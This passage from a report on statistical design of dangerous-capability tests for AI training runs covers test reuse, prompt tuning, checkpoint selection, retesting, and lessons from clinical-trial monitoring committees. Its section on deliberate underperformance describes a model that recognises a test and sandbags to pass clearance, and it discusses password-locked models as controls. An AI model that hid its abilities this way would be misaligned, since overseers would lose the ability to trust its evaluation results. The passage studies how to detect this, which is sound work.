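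Reusing tasks is nevertheless the right choice for measuring change. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated showed no meaningful difference between the runs. Comparing them task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. A developer can therefore keep a fixed set of tasks to follow the trend and draw new ones to decide whether a checkpoint is above 20%. If it does not have enough new tasks for every checkpoint, it can save them for the tests that could stop the run.

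### Tuning on the test

The bias is different when developers use the scores to decide what to do next. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that once the choice of model depends on feedback from a test, the model and the test are no longer independent. The dependence arises even if the questions stay hidden and never enter the training data.

In theory, reusing questions can distort scores severely. If k models are fixed in advance, the largest error among their scores on n questions grows only with √(log k / n). But the error can grow exponentially faster in k when each new model depends on earlier scores, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and the usual bound on the error becomes useless once there are about as many models as questions. With 200 tasks, a team that makes a few prompt changes a day would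 reach that point within months.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks to test how much reusing questions could distort scores. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, received limited feedback from the leaderboard, and combined the rules that had done well. When the leaderboard reported new records for the overall score, the gap between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks (at the 90th percentile of trials). When it reported results on separate tasks, the gap was 8.4 points. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors.

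Experience with ordinary reuse is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models scored lower on new versions of well-known image benchmarks, but the better models stayed ahead. It explains this by the similarity between models, which limits how much anyone can exploit a test's quirks.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models and chose their training settings using either the test data or separate data. Using the test data inflated the scores significantly. But on 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

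Stable rankings offer only limited reassurance in safety testing, because decisions against a fixed threshold depend on the score itself. If tuning adds three points to every model's score, the order stays the same, but a model with a true rate of 18% scores 21%.

Prompt tuning is the most likely source of such a shift. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call it the winner's curse in adaptive benchmarking. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions, then compared ways of reporting the result. The highest score among the shortlisted prompts exceeded the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, and by 5.2 points for one method with the smallest tuning budget.

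Part of that gap may be real. The reference value gives higher-scoring prompts on the shortlist only slightly more weight, so prompts scoring 30% and 35% get weights of about 49% and 51%. This keeps it close to the shortlist's average, and a prompt that really is better than the others will exceed it without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can reflect the choice of reporting rule as well as estimation error.

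A dangerous-capability test should measure performance with the best available prompt rather than the average over prompts, because an attacker would use the best one. The developer should choose that prompt on one set of tasks and score it on another. If it used the same 200 tasks to choose among ten equally good prompts and reported the winner's score, that score would be about three points too high on average (again with a correlation of 0.5), and the false alarm rate at the threshold would be about 14%. METR's *autonomy evals guide* describes using new tasks to measure the effect of METR's own elicitation, because the regular suite had influenced how METR built its tools.

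Training on the tasks, or on feedback from them, can bias the score in either direction. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test in which a model has to find a security flaw in some code. A model that saw the flaw in training may solve the task from memory, which is weak evidence that it can find new flaws. Downward bias is more dangerous. If a developer adjusts its safety training until the model fails the 200 tasks, the score may fall much further than the ability does, and the model may pass a clearance test that it would fail on fresh tasks.

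Developers can also limit what the test reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to reuse a held-out test set many times without overfitting to it. Methods of this kind add noise to the answers, so analysts learn less about individual questions. A score from only 200 tasks is already noisy, so little more noise can be added. A simpler option is to keep the final test away from the people who train the model and tune its prompts, and tell them only whether the model passed.

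### The highest of twelve scores

Taking the highest of several checkpoint scores causes a similar bias, even without any tuning. The highest of twelve independent scores from equally capable checkpoints is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true rate, or 4.6 points in the 200-task example. If all the checkpoints answer the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bias falls to about 3.3 points, because the shared error raises or lowers all the scores together.

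Using a run's highest score to decide whether to clear it errs on the side of caution. A developer that clears a run only if its highest score is below 14.5% will almost never clear one that has stayed at the threshold, but it will also reject most runs at 12%. For the same reason, it is reasonable to compile every snapshot's scores for decision-makers, as Anthropic does, provided they know how many scores there were.

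The highest score is a misleading estimate of what the model can do because it tends to rise with the number of tests. With the true rate still at 20%, the highest score averages 22.9% for four independent tests, 24.6% for twelve and 25.5% for 24. A developer that tested its new model more often than its last one would, on average, report the new model as more dangerous even if both had the same true rate.

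The bias is much smaller when one checkpoint is far ahead, since that checkpoint will usually score highest even without luck. To check whether the top-scoring checkpoint is far ahead, the developer can run it again on fresh tasks and use only the second score as the estimate. If all twelve checkpoints are equally capable, the second score will be 4.6 points lower on average, and that drop is not evidence that the model has lost any ability.

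### Changes to the test between looks

A model's score also depends on the prompt, tools, time limit and grader. *CreditAudit* (2026) makes this point about everyday instructions, such as a required output format, and argues that a leaderboard with one fixed set of instructions ignores how much results vary with them. If the developer changes the test between two checkpoints, the difference in scores reflects both the training and the change to the test.

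The second effect can be larger than the first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in a set of narrow hacking tasks were solved only when agents could use at least 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If the same were true of the 200-task suite, a model's score could rise from 14% to 22% with no further training. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, from roughly two hours of a skilled person's work to roughly 14.

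A fixed limit does not avoid the problem, because a limit that was high enough for one checkpoint may be too low for a later one. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

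A new grader can have an equally large effect. Suppose the old grader was accurate and the new one wrongly accepts 5% of failed answers. A model that solves 20% of the tasks fails the other 80%, so its score rises by four points and sets off the alarm about 30% of the time. Running more tasks makes the alarm go off more often. With 2,000 tasks, the alarm bound is only about 1.75 points above the threshold, so the four-point error would set off the alarm almost every time.

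Because checkpoints are saved, the developer can measure the effect of new settings directly by rerunning the previous checkpoint with them on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If only the grader has changed, the developer just needs to regrade the old answers. If the new settings bring out more ability, the developer should also reconsider earlier clearances, because the old scores underestimated those checkpoints.

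An e-process can tolerate some changes partway through a test. The gambler's money doesn't tend to grow as long as the model's success rate on each new task is at most 20%, whatever the settings. A developer can therefore raise the token limit after 100 tasks and continue, as long as it makes the change before seeing any results that the change affects. An alarm then means that the rate exceeded 20% under at least one setting, which is what an alarm rule should detect. This approach doesn't work for clearance, because it would show only that the rate was below 20% under at least one setting.

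Changes to the task set need their own correction. Suppose a model solves 30% of the easier tasks and 10% of the harder ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, its score averages 20%. If the developer adds easier tasks until they make up 70% of the set, the average rises to 24%.

A developer that fixed the intended mix in advance, as Hait recommends, can weight the results back to half and half. Running the intended mix from the start is better, because weighted results from 200 tasks in the 70:30 suite would be only about as precise as results from 168 unweighted tasks. Weighting also works only if the new easy tasks are about as easy as the old ones.

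Moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the test. Gekker and colleagues say that experts should agree on the threshold at the design stage rather than debate it during the evaluation.

### Deliberate underperformance

All of these remedies assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Dangerous-capability tests often support an argument from inability, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes as the claim that a model can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary capability. A low score supports that claim only if the model could not have scored higher.

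Suppose a model could solve 30% of the tasks but deliberately fails half of those. Its score will be around 15%, and with 200 tasks the clearance rule will pass it about 42% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the rule will pass it almost every time. Stricter boundaries and smaller error budgets don't help much either, because they limit chance errors, and the model is failing on purpose. Kaur makes the related point that if a model makes a single decision to behave differently whenever it detects an evaluation, the combined results of many tests carry no more information than that one decision.

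As with weak elicitation, an alarm remains credible, but the absence of an alarm loses its value. Kaur measures this by comparing how often a red-teaming campaign succeeds against models with and without a dangerous ability. If those rates are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If holding back lowers the success rate against dangerous models to 50%, a failed campaign cuts those odds by less than half.

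A control model that never hides its abilities will make the procedure look better than it is. Evaluators can use a harder control, such as a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They can also fine-tune the checkpoint on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, or compare its results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that require the same skills. None of these checks gives an error rate that a developer could add to the 2.5%.

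### Retesting until the model passes

People can cause the same kind of wrong clearance without any help from the model. If a developer retests a checkpoint on new tasks until it passes, with up to five attempts, the chance of clearing a model at the threshold is

1 − 0.975^5 = 11.9%.

If the attempts reuse the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 9%.

Developers have an understandable reason to retest, because a safe model at 15% passes a single clearance only 42% of the time but has a 93% chance of passing at least one of five. The mistake is discarding the results of the failed attempts. Five attempts on new tasks produce 1,000 results. A single planned test of that size, with O'Brien-Fleming looks after every 200 tasks, would clear the 15% model more than 98% of the time and would still have a 2.5% chance of clearing a model at the threshold. Planning a larger test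 is therefore better than retesting, whether the model is safe or at the threshold.

Sometimes a test is faulty, perhaps because the servers crashed or the grader stopped working. But evaluators may look for faults only when they dislike the result. Suppose they find a reason to throw out a third of the tests that fail to clear the model, never question a pass, and repeat the test until a result stands. The chance of a wrong clearance rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, even if each reason sounds plausible. To prevent this, they can list the grounds for discarding a test in advance, have someone who hasn't seen the score apply them, and record every test they start.

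### How likely an alarm is to be right

The share of alarms that are correct depends partly on how common crossings are, so a false alarm rate of 2.5% does not mean that 97.5% of alarms are correct. Suppose 5% of the checkpoints that a developer tests have crossed the threshold, with a true rate of 28%, and the rest are exactly at 20%. Out of 1,000 tests, 50 involve a crossing, and 39 of those set off the alarm if the test has 78% power. The other 950 produce about 24 false alarms. So 39 of the 63 alarms, or about 62%, are correct.

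The same calculation is easier with odds. Before the test, the odds of a crossing are 1 to 19. An alarm is 31.2 times as likely from a model at 28% as from one at 20% (78% divided by 2.5%), so it multiplies the odds by 31.2. A second test on 200 fresh tasks multiplies the odds again, by 31.2 if it raises an alarm and by 0.226 if it does not (22% divided by 97.5%).

| Chance of a crossing before testing | After one alarm | After a second alarm | After an alarm and then a quiet test |
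|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 91% | 7% |
| 5% | 62% | 98% | 27% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.6% | 64% |

The last column matters most in practice. If the chance that the model has crossed the threshold was 5% before testing, it is still 27% after one alarm and one quiet test. The quiet test does not show that the alarm was false, because the test would miss 22% of real crossings. If the developer required two alarms before acting, power would drop from 78% to 61%.

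A larger follow-up, like the 600-task test suggested earlier, solves this. At the 2.5% level, its alarm bound is 23.2%, and it detects a model at 28% more than 99% of the time. If the follow-up raises no alarm, the chance of a crossing falls to less than 1%. The power of the two tests together is still almost 78%.

A retest after an alarm has to use new tasks. A second alarm on new tasks raises the chance of a crossing from 62% to 98%, but a second alarm on the original 200 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two tests, raises it to only about 88%. New tasks would not correct a fault in the grader, so someone should also read a sample of the answers it accepted. The retest should use the saved checkpoint that set off the alarm, not a later one.

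Real models vary and are not all at 20% or 28%. If all the checkpoints that had not crossed the threshold were at 18%, where false alarms are much rarer, a single alarm would be right about 93% of the time. But a model that has only just crossed, say at 22%, will often fail to set off a second alarm even with 600 tasks. A developer that wants to catch such models has to decide before the first alarm how far above the threshold a model must be to matter, and make the second test large enough to detect that difference.

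## How data monitoring committees review clinical trials

When a trial result crosses a boundary set in advance, someone still has to decide what to do. In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee considers this first. The committee is a small group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, makes the final decision.

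An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed data monitoring committees in 1967, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The group reasoned that somebody had to check the interim results to keep patients safe, but that the people who designed and ran the trial could not be fully objective about them.

Simply knowing the early results can damage a trial. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017) explain in *Data monitoring committees* that these results can lead doctors and patients to prejudge the outcome, so that fewer patients enroll, take their assigned treatment or stay to the end. Access to the results is also a problem for sponsors when another trial's findings suggest changing the main outcome measure, because a sponsor that has seen its own interim data will usually know whether the change would help its drug.

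### Members and charter

*Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) draws on focus groups, a two-day expert meeting and a survey of 143 committee members and organizers. The Initiative, a public-private partnership, says that a committee needs at least a clinician who knows the disease and a biostatistician who knows interim monitoring, and that the chair should have served on a committee before. Trials with high risks or vulnerable participants may also need an ethicist or a patient advocate.

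The FDA advises that committee members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee, and no other role in the trial. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. But the experts who know a field best have often worked with the companies in it, and Calis and colleagues warn that very strict rules would leave few qualified people. They would allow minor connections, such as past service on a committee for one of the sponsor's other products, if the member discloses them. Training is also scarce. Fleming and colleagues cite an unpublished survey in which only 8% of members said they had been trained for the role.

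The committee works under a charter, which it and the sponsor should agree on before the first patient enrolls. The charter sets out the committee's purpose, meeting schedule and quorum, who may attend each part of a meeting, what data members will see, and the statistical plan for interim analyses. FDA recommends a statement that the committee will not redesign the trial after seeing unblinded data, meaning results separated by treatment group.

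Charters have become longer and more legalistic, and Fleming and colleagues think this weakens committees. Some charters limit the number of meetings, confine members to safety data or require formal votes. Fleming and colleagues would prefer a charter that sets out principles and a chair who leads members to a consensus. The statistical plan needs to be rigid, but nobody can list beforehand every side effect or data problem that members may have to discuss.

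Many smaller trials use less formal monitoring. According to *Guidelines for data and safety monitoring for clinical trials* (Dixon, Freedman and colleagues, 2006), the research team itself monitors most first-stage trials, partly independent committees monitor most second-stage trials, and fully independent committees monitor most large final-stage trials. Full committees rarely meet more than twice a year, and their meetings are hard to arrange at short notice. A committee whose members work near one another can respond faster to an unexpected reaction, though it will look less objective. Some early trials also set a number of adverse events that triggers an extra review.

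### One review, from data to recommendation

Before a meeting, the trial's data center sends the latest records to an independent statistician, who combines them with the list of who received which treatment. The statistician then prepares a two-part report. The open part covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality for all patients together. The closed part compares deaths, side effects and benefits between the groups. The committee approves the layout of the tables in advance, but members can ask for other analyses.

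The trial's leaders and representatives of the sponsor may attend the open session. They can explain a delay in the data, for example, or tell the committee about a related trial. Only the committee and the independent statistician stay for the closed session that follows. Fleming and colleagues suggest also holding a closed session before the open one, to make clear that the committee is in charge of the meeting.

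In closed session, members compare the main result with its statistical boundary and then look at the other outcomes. They may ask for an unplanned analysis or call an extra meeting without telling the sponsor, because the request could reveal that something is wrong. For the same reason, Calis and colleagues say that a sponsor must not use its contract with the statistical center to limit what the center may analyze.

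Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue. The FDA says the report to the sponsor can then be a single sentence, with no results by treatment group. If the committee recommends a change, it includes only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The recommendation goes to a steering committee or to senior people with the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial.

The committee has no power to stop a trial, and the sponsor can refuse its recommendations. CTTI (2025) advises the two sides to try to resolve the disagreement first. If they fail, the sponsor decides, but it should send its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to regulators and to the ethics boards that oversee the trial. Either can then act independently, including by stopping the trial.

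### Why boundaries guide the committee without binding it

A boundary normally concerns one outcome, but the committee has to judge the whole treatment. A drug may cross its boundary for preventing heart attacks before there is enough data to tell whether it damages the liver. Before a trial stops for benefit, the FDA wants the committee and sponsor to consider safety, how long the benefit lasts, and the results in important groups of patients.

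A committee can continue a trial after the result crosses the boundary for benefit without raising the chance of wrongly declaring a useless drug effective. Stopping early for harm doesn't raise that chance either, since nobody will then claim that the drug works. The chance does rise if the committee stops the trial and declares a benefit before the result crosses the boundary.

This is one reason committees usually accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm. Another is that patients in the trial may be hurt while the committee waits for more evidence. Doctors can also decline to use a new drug that hasn't been shown to help, even without proof that it harms people. But repeated checks for harm produce false alarms, and a committee that acts on one may stop the trial of a useful treatment. FDA therefore sees a case for requiring stronger evidence of harm when the drug seems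 to improve the trial's main outcome, because doctors would then have to weigh the harm against the benefit. The same applies, perhaps more strongly, to a treatment already in wide use, since weak evidence may not persuade doctors to give it up.

### Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial: stopping for benefit

The propranolol trial described earlier had seven planned looks at the data and a two-sided error rate of 5%. Its test statistic measured propranolol's advantage over placebo in preventing deaths, in standard errors.

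| Look | Test statistic | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

An analyst using the ordinary limit of 1.96 each time would have stopped the trial at the second look. The board waited two more years, until October 1981. By then the result was also unlikely to change. Even if propranolol had had no further effect, the final statistic would have had about a 93% chance of exceeding the last bound of 2.06. This calculation assumes, as the boundary did, that the looks were equally informative. Earlier in 1981, a Norwegian trial of timolol, a similar drug, had also reported fewer deaths.

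*A Randomized Trial of Propranolol in Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction* (1982) reported that after an average of about two years, 138 of 1,916 patients on propranolol had died (7.2%), compared with 188 of 1,921 on placebo (9.8%). That is about 26 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Patients on placebo went without an effective drug while the board waited for stronger evidence. But if the board had stopped the trial at the second look, other doctors would have had to rely on a result that repeated looks at the data, without correction, could easily have produced by chance.

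### Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: stopping for harm

The arrhythmia trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent some of these deaths. The trial enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

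The results crossed the trial's boundary for harm in April 1989, and the trial stopped two drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators' *Preliminary Report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 33 of 730 patients on these drugs had died from an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. In total, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo had died.

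The board had first reviewed these outcomes in 1988, with the groups under coded labels. Most of the sudden deaths were already in one group, which turned out to be the patients on active drugs. In the paper by Fleming and colleagues, experts agreed that such codes are counterproductive and may even endanger patients, although some people argue that they keep a committee objective. When one group is doing slightly better, the committee needs to know which one it is, because it should wait for strong proof of benefit but may need to act quickly on signs of harm. The FDA adds that coded results offer little secrecy, and it treats any comparison of group A with group B as unblinded.

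The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it. A trial with a boundary only for benefit would have had no agreed stopping point for either result.

### Women's Health Initiative: several outcomes at once

The hormone trial posed a harder problem, because the treatment seemed to prevent some diseases and cause others. The investigators gave 16,608 healthy women aged 50 to 79 either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. The investigators hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease, but worried that the treatment would cause breast cancer.

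*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) describes the trial's monitoring plan. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary for benefit allowed a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, and the boundaries for harm allowed 5%. Breast cancer had its own boundary, and a Bonferroni correction made the boundaries stricter for the seven other monitored outcomes, including strokes and hip fractures. A global index counted each woman's first serious event of any monitored kind. If breast cancer crossed its boundary, the index would help the board judge whether the harms outweighed the benefits overall.

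By late 1999, the board had seen small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. No result had crossed a boundary, so the trial continued. In 2000 and again in 2001, the board had the investigators tell the women about the increased risks, which gave up some confidentiality so that the women could decide whether to remain in the trial.

On 31 May 2002, the breast cancer statistic was 3.19 standard errors in the direction of harm, beyond the bound of 2.32. The global index was also in the direction of harm, at 1.62. The board recommended stopping the trial after an average follow-up of 5.2 years. The hormone group had 166 cases of invasive breast cancer, and the slightly smaller placebo group had 124. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, eight more strokes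 and eight more blood clots in the lungs. There were also six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

The evidence on breast cancer looks weaker in an ordinary analysis. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of new cases in the two groups, was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.59). This corresponds to a statistic of about 1.95, which would not have crossed the boundary. The planned test gave more weight to cancers that appeared later because the investigators expected any effect to take years to develop. The weighting was legitimate because they chose it in advance. With a few more months of data, the count was 199 cases against 150, and the hazard ratio was 1.24.

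A companion trial of estrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, continued until February 2004, when NIH stopped it, mainly because strokes had increased with no benefit to the heart. No result had crossed a boundary, and the board's members disagreed about whether to stop, so NIH made the decision.

### Do trials that stop early exaggerate the benefit?

Like the model tests described earlier, trials that stop early because of a strong result tend to overstate it. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) measured this overstatement by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early for benefit.

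Relative risk is the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. For example, if the completed trials showed that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, a typical stopped trial would have shown a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The gap was largest when the stopped trials had recorded fewer than 500 events, as the propranolol trial did with 326 deaths. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap.

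Defenders of group-sequential methods, including the statisticians Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected to comparing trials stopped early with completed trials. Early stopping removes the trials with the luckiest early results from the completed group, so those that remain tend to underestimate the effect.

Suppose many identical trials test a drug that works, each with 90% power and one O'Brien-Fleming interim analysis halfway through. About 31% of the trials stop at that analysis, and their estimates of the effect are on average 50% too high. The other 69% run to the end, and their estimates are on average about 11% too low. If all the trials are averaged, weighted by size, the two errors cancel exactly. Leaving out the stopped trials would make the drug look less effective than it is.

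This selection probably explains only part of the gap. If the drug's true relative risk is 0.8, the stopped trials in this example would have a relative risk about 0.87 times that of the completed ones, which is much closer to 1 than 0.71 is. Trials that stop before the halfway point, or with very few events, exaggerate the benefit more. Some of the trials that Bassler and colleagues collected also lacked a formal stopping rule.

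The two sides are partly answering different questions. A researcher who combines all the trials of a drug should include the ones that stopped early, but a doctor who has only one trial, and knows it stopped early, should expect the real benefit to be smaller than the published one. The boundary limits the chance that the benefit is entirely false, but it does not correct the estimate of its size.

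### When confidentiality and independence fail

Breaches of confidentiality are rare, but Fleming and colleagues consider them extremely serious because they can irreparably bias the rest of a trial. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the clearest cases, a trial of the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion. The trial had to show that the drug did not greatly increase heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. After a quarter of the planned events, 35 had occurred in the drug group and 59 in the placebo group. The sponsor made these results public in 2015, while the trial was still running.

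The difference was about 2.5 standard errors, enough to look like strong evidence that the drug protected the heart. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary with four looks would have required 4.05 standard errors at that stage. In the next quarter of the events, 55 occurred in the drug group and 43 in the placebo group. That brought the totals at the halfway point to 90 and 102, a difference that could easily have been chance. By then, the academic researchers leading the trial had recommended ending it because of the disclosure, so it never answered the question it was designed to answer.

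A committee can also find that a sponsor is presenting the results misleadingly. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board wrote to the company and to US health agencies to object that this figure came from outdated data and that newer results showed 69% to 74%. One of the agencies made the dispute public, and within days AstraZeneca published a figure of 76% based on more complete data. The board could correct the record quickly because the government was helping to run the trial. Members who work only for a company may be unable to do so, since they usually sign confidentiality agreements that last well beyond the end of the trial. Fleming and colleagues report that similar conflicts have led experts to consider some form of mediation.

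Sponsors can also weaken a committee's independence through its contracts. Fleming and colleagues found that some contracts require members to compensate the sponsor for legal losses, or protect members from lawsuits only if they use the sponsor's lawyers. Several members have had to defend themselves in court or give evidence. A member who fears being sued by injured patients or investors has a personal reason to prefer one recommendation over another.

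### Which guidance is in force

US rules require a data monitoring committee only for trials that test emergency treatments on patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA strongly recommends a committee if participants are at risk of death or serious illness. A short trial may treat every patient before a committee has time to meet, so the FDA suggests planned pauses, for instance before each increase in dose, or a single independent monitor who can work faster.

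FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is still in force. The 2024 draft would replace it, but FDA still listed the draft as not in effect in July 2026. The draft addresses committees that oversee several trials of one drug, and adaptive trials, whose designs change in planned ways as results arrive. FDA thinks an ordinary committee can handle simple adaptive designs, including group-sequential ones, but that a separate group may be better for complicated ones.

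The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, has covered interim analyses and monitoring committees in its E9 guideline since 1998. In June 2025, ICH endorsed a draft on adaptive trials, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for public consultation. FDA published the US version of the draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), in September. In June 2026, ICH finalized an annex to its guideline on good clinical practice. The annex covers topics such as decentralized trials and data from routine care, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

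CTTI's recommendations have no legal force. Its current page is dated March 2025, but the advice closely follows what Calis and colleagues published in 2017.

NIH, which funds many trials, is revising its 1998 policy on data and safety monitoring. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* reports that the draft, released on 2 November 2026, would extend monitoring requirements from clinical trials to all the clinical research NIH supports, almost two thirds of which consists of other kinds of study. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan before work with participants begins, and the amount of oversight would depend on the risk. NIH is accepting comments until 6 January 2027.

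## Whether committee practice suits frontier model training

None of these rules apply to AI developers, but a developer could still copy a trial committee. In a training run, as in a trial, results arrive in stages while the people in charge have strong reasons to continue. Other features of a trial have only a partial counterpart in model training, or none.

### Where a training run differs from a trial

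A randomized trial compares two groups of patients over the same period, so if hospitals improve their care halfway through, both groups benefit and the comparison stays fair. A capability test has no such control group. It compares one model's score with a fixed number, so a more generous grader looks the same as a more capable model. A developer can partly replace the control group by retesting one old checkpoint alongside each new one, since a shift in the old checkpoint's score points to a change in the test. This check is weak on a small suite. If the old checkpoint answers the same 200 tasks twice, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, its score will typically change by about 2.8 points by chance alone.

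Uplift studies are an exception because they randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so a trial committee could monitor one with few changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends watching dropout rates in each group as the study runs and setting thresholds in advance for reviewing the data, pausing enrollment or stopping.

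A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so a committee that is unsure can wait for more patients, as the board of the propranolol trial did for two years. In model training, the next checkpoint is a different model, so a committee that wants more evidence about the current one has to run more tasks on the saved checkpoint. This is easier than recruiting patients.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for drug-style approval of frontier AI, would have monitoring teams mainly compare a model's progress with the projections the developer made when it applied for permission to train. These projections are another fixed reference, and could give an earlier warning than the threshold does. If the developer projected a 15% success rate and the true rate is 20%, a test of 200 tasks at the 2.5% level would detect the difference about half the time.

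Full blinding is impossible, since developers need to see general benchmark scores to do their work, and these scores rise and fall with dangerous abilities. Completely separating evaluators from developers would also weaken the tests. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to work closely with post-training teams, who know how to bring out a model's abilities. But a company can hide the tasks and scores of the test that decides whether training continues from its developers, and give everyone a separate practice set.

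The people at risk in a clinical trial have agreed to take part, and the committee can count deaths among them and warn them, as the hormone trial's board did. The people at risk from a dangerous model are mostly outsiders who have not agreed to the risk. Capability tests measure what the model can do, and a committee that waited for evidence of harm would act too late. A committee for model training would therefore have to act on capability scores, and it would need a member who represents the public.

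The committee's timetable would also have to change. Full trial committees rarely meet more than twice a year, while twelve evenly spaced checkpoints in a four-month training run are about ten days apart. The Forum reports that automated comparisons take days, and closer assessments of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A committee for model training would need members on call and an analyst who could start a follow-up test without a meeting.

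A pause is easier to reverse in training than in a trial. The developer can resume from the saved checkpoint, having lost only time and the use of expensive computers, whereas a trial that has published its results can rarely continue as before. This favors pausing training on weaker evidence than would justify stopping a trial. The main argument against doing so is competition. Anthropic warns that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe. It still says it would strongly consider pausing to make its own models safer. The practical answer for a committee is to keep pauses short and rare, which requires a quick confirmation test.

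### The nearest existing arrangements

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a trial-style monitoring committee for AI training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closest, but it concerns a single US project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The project would have to halt at set risk thresholds and make a positive case for safety at formal checkpoints. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could approve or reject the training of new models, whereas a trial committee can only make recommendations.

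Companies mostly leave such decisions to their executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve developers had a board-level risk committee with oversight. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. Google may involve outsiders "as needed", but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, points out that Google does not specify who can block a deployment.

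Anthropic has more detailed rules for outside review. Its own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. These two bodies need to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk that other developers already create.

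An outside review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold. That decision concerned its research as a whole, so it isn't obvious that any particular model now triggers the requirement. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

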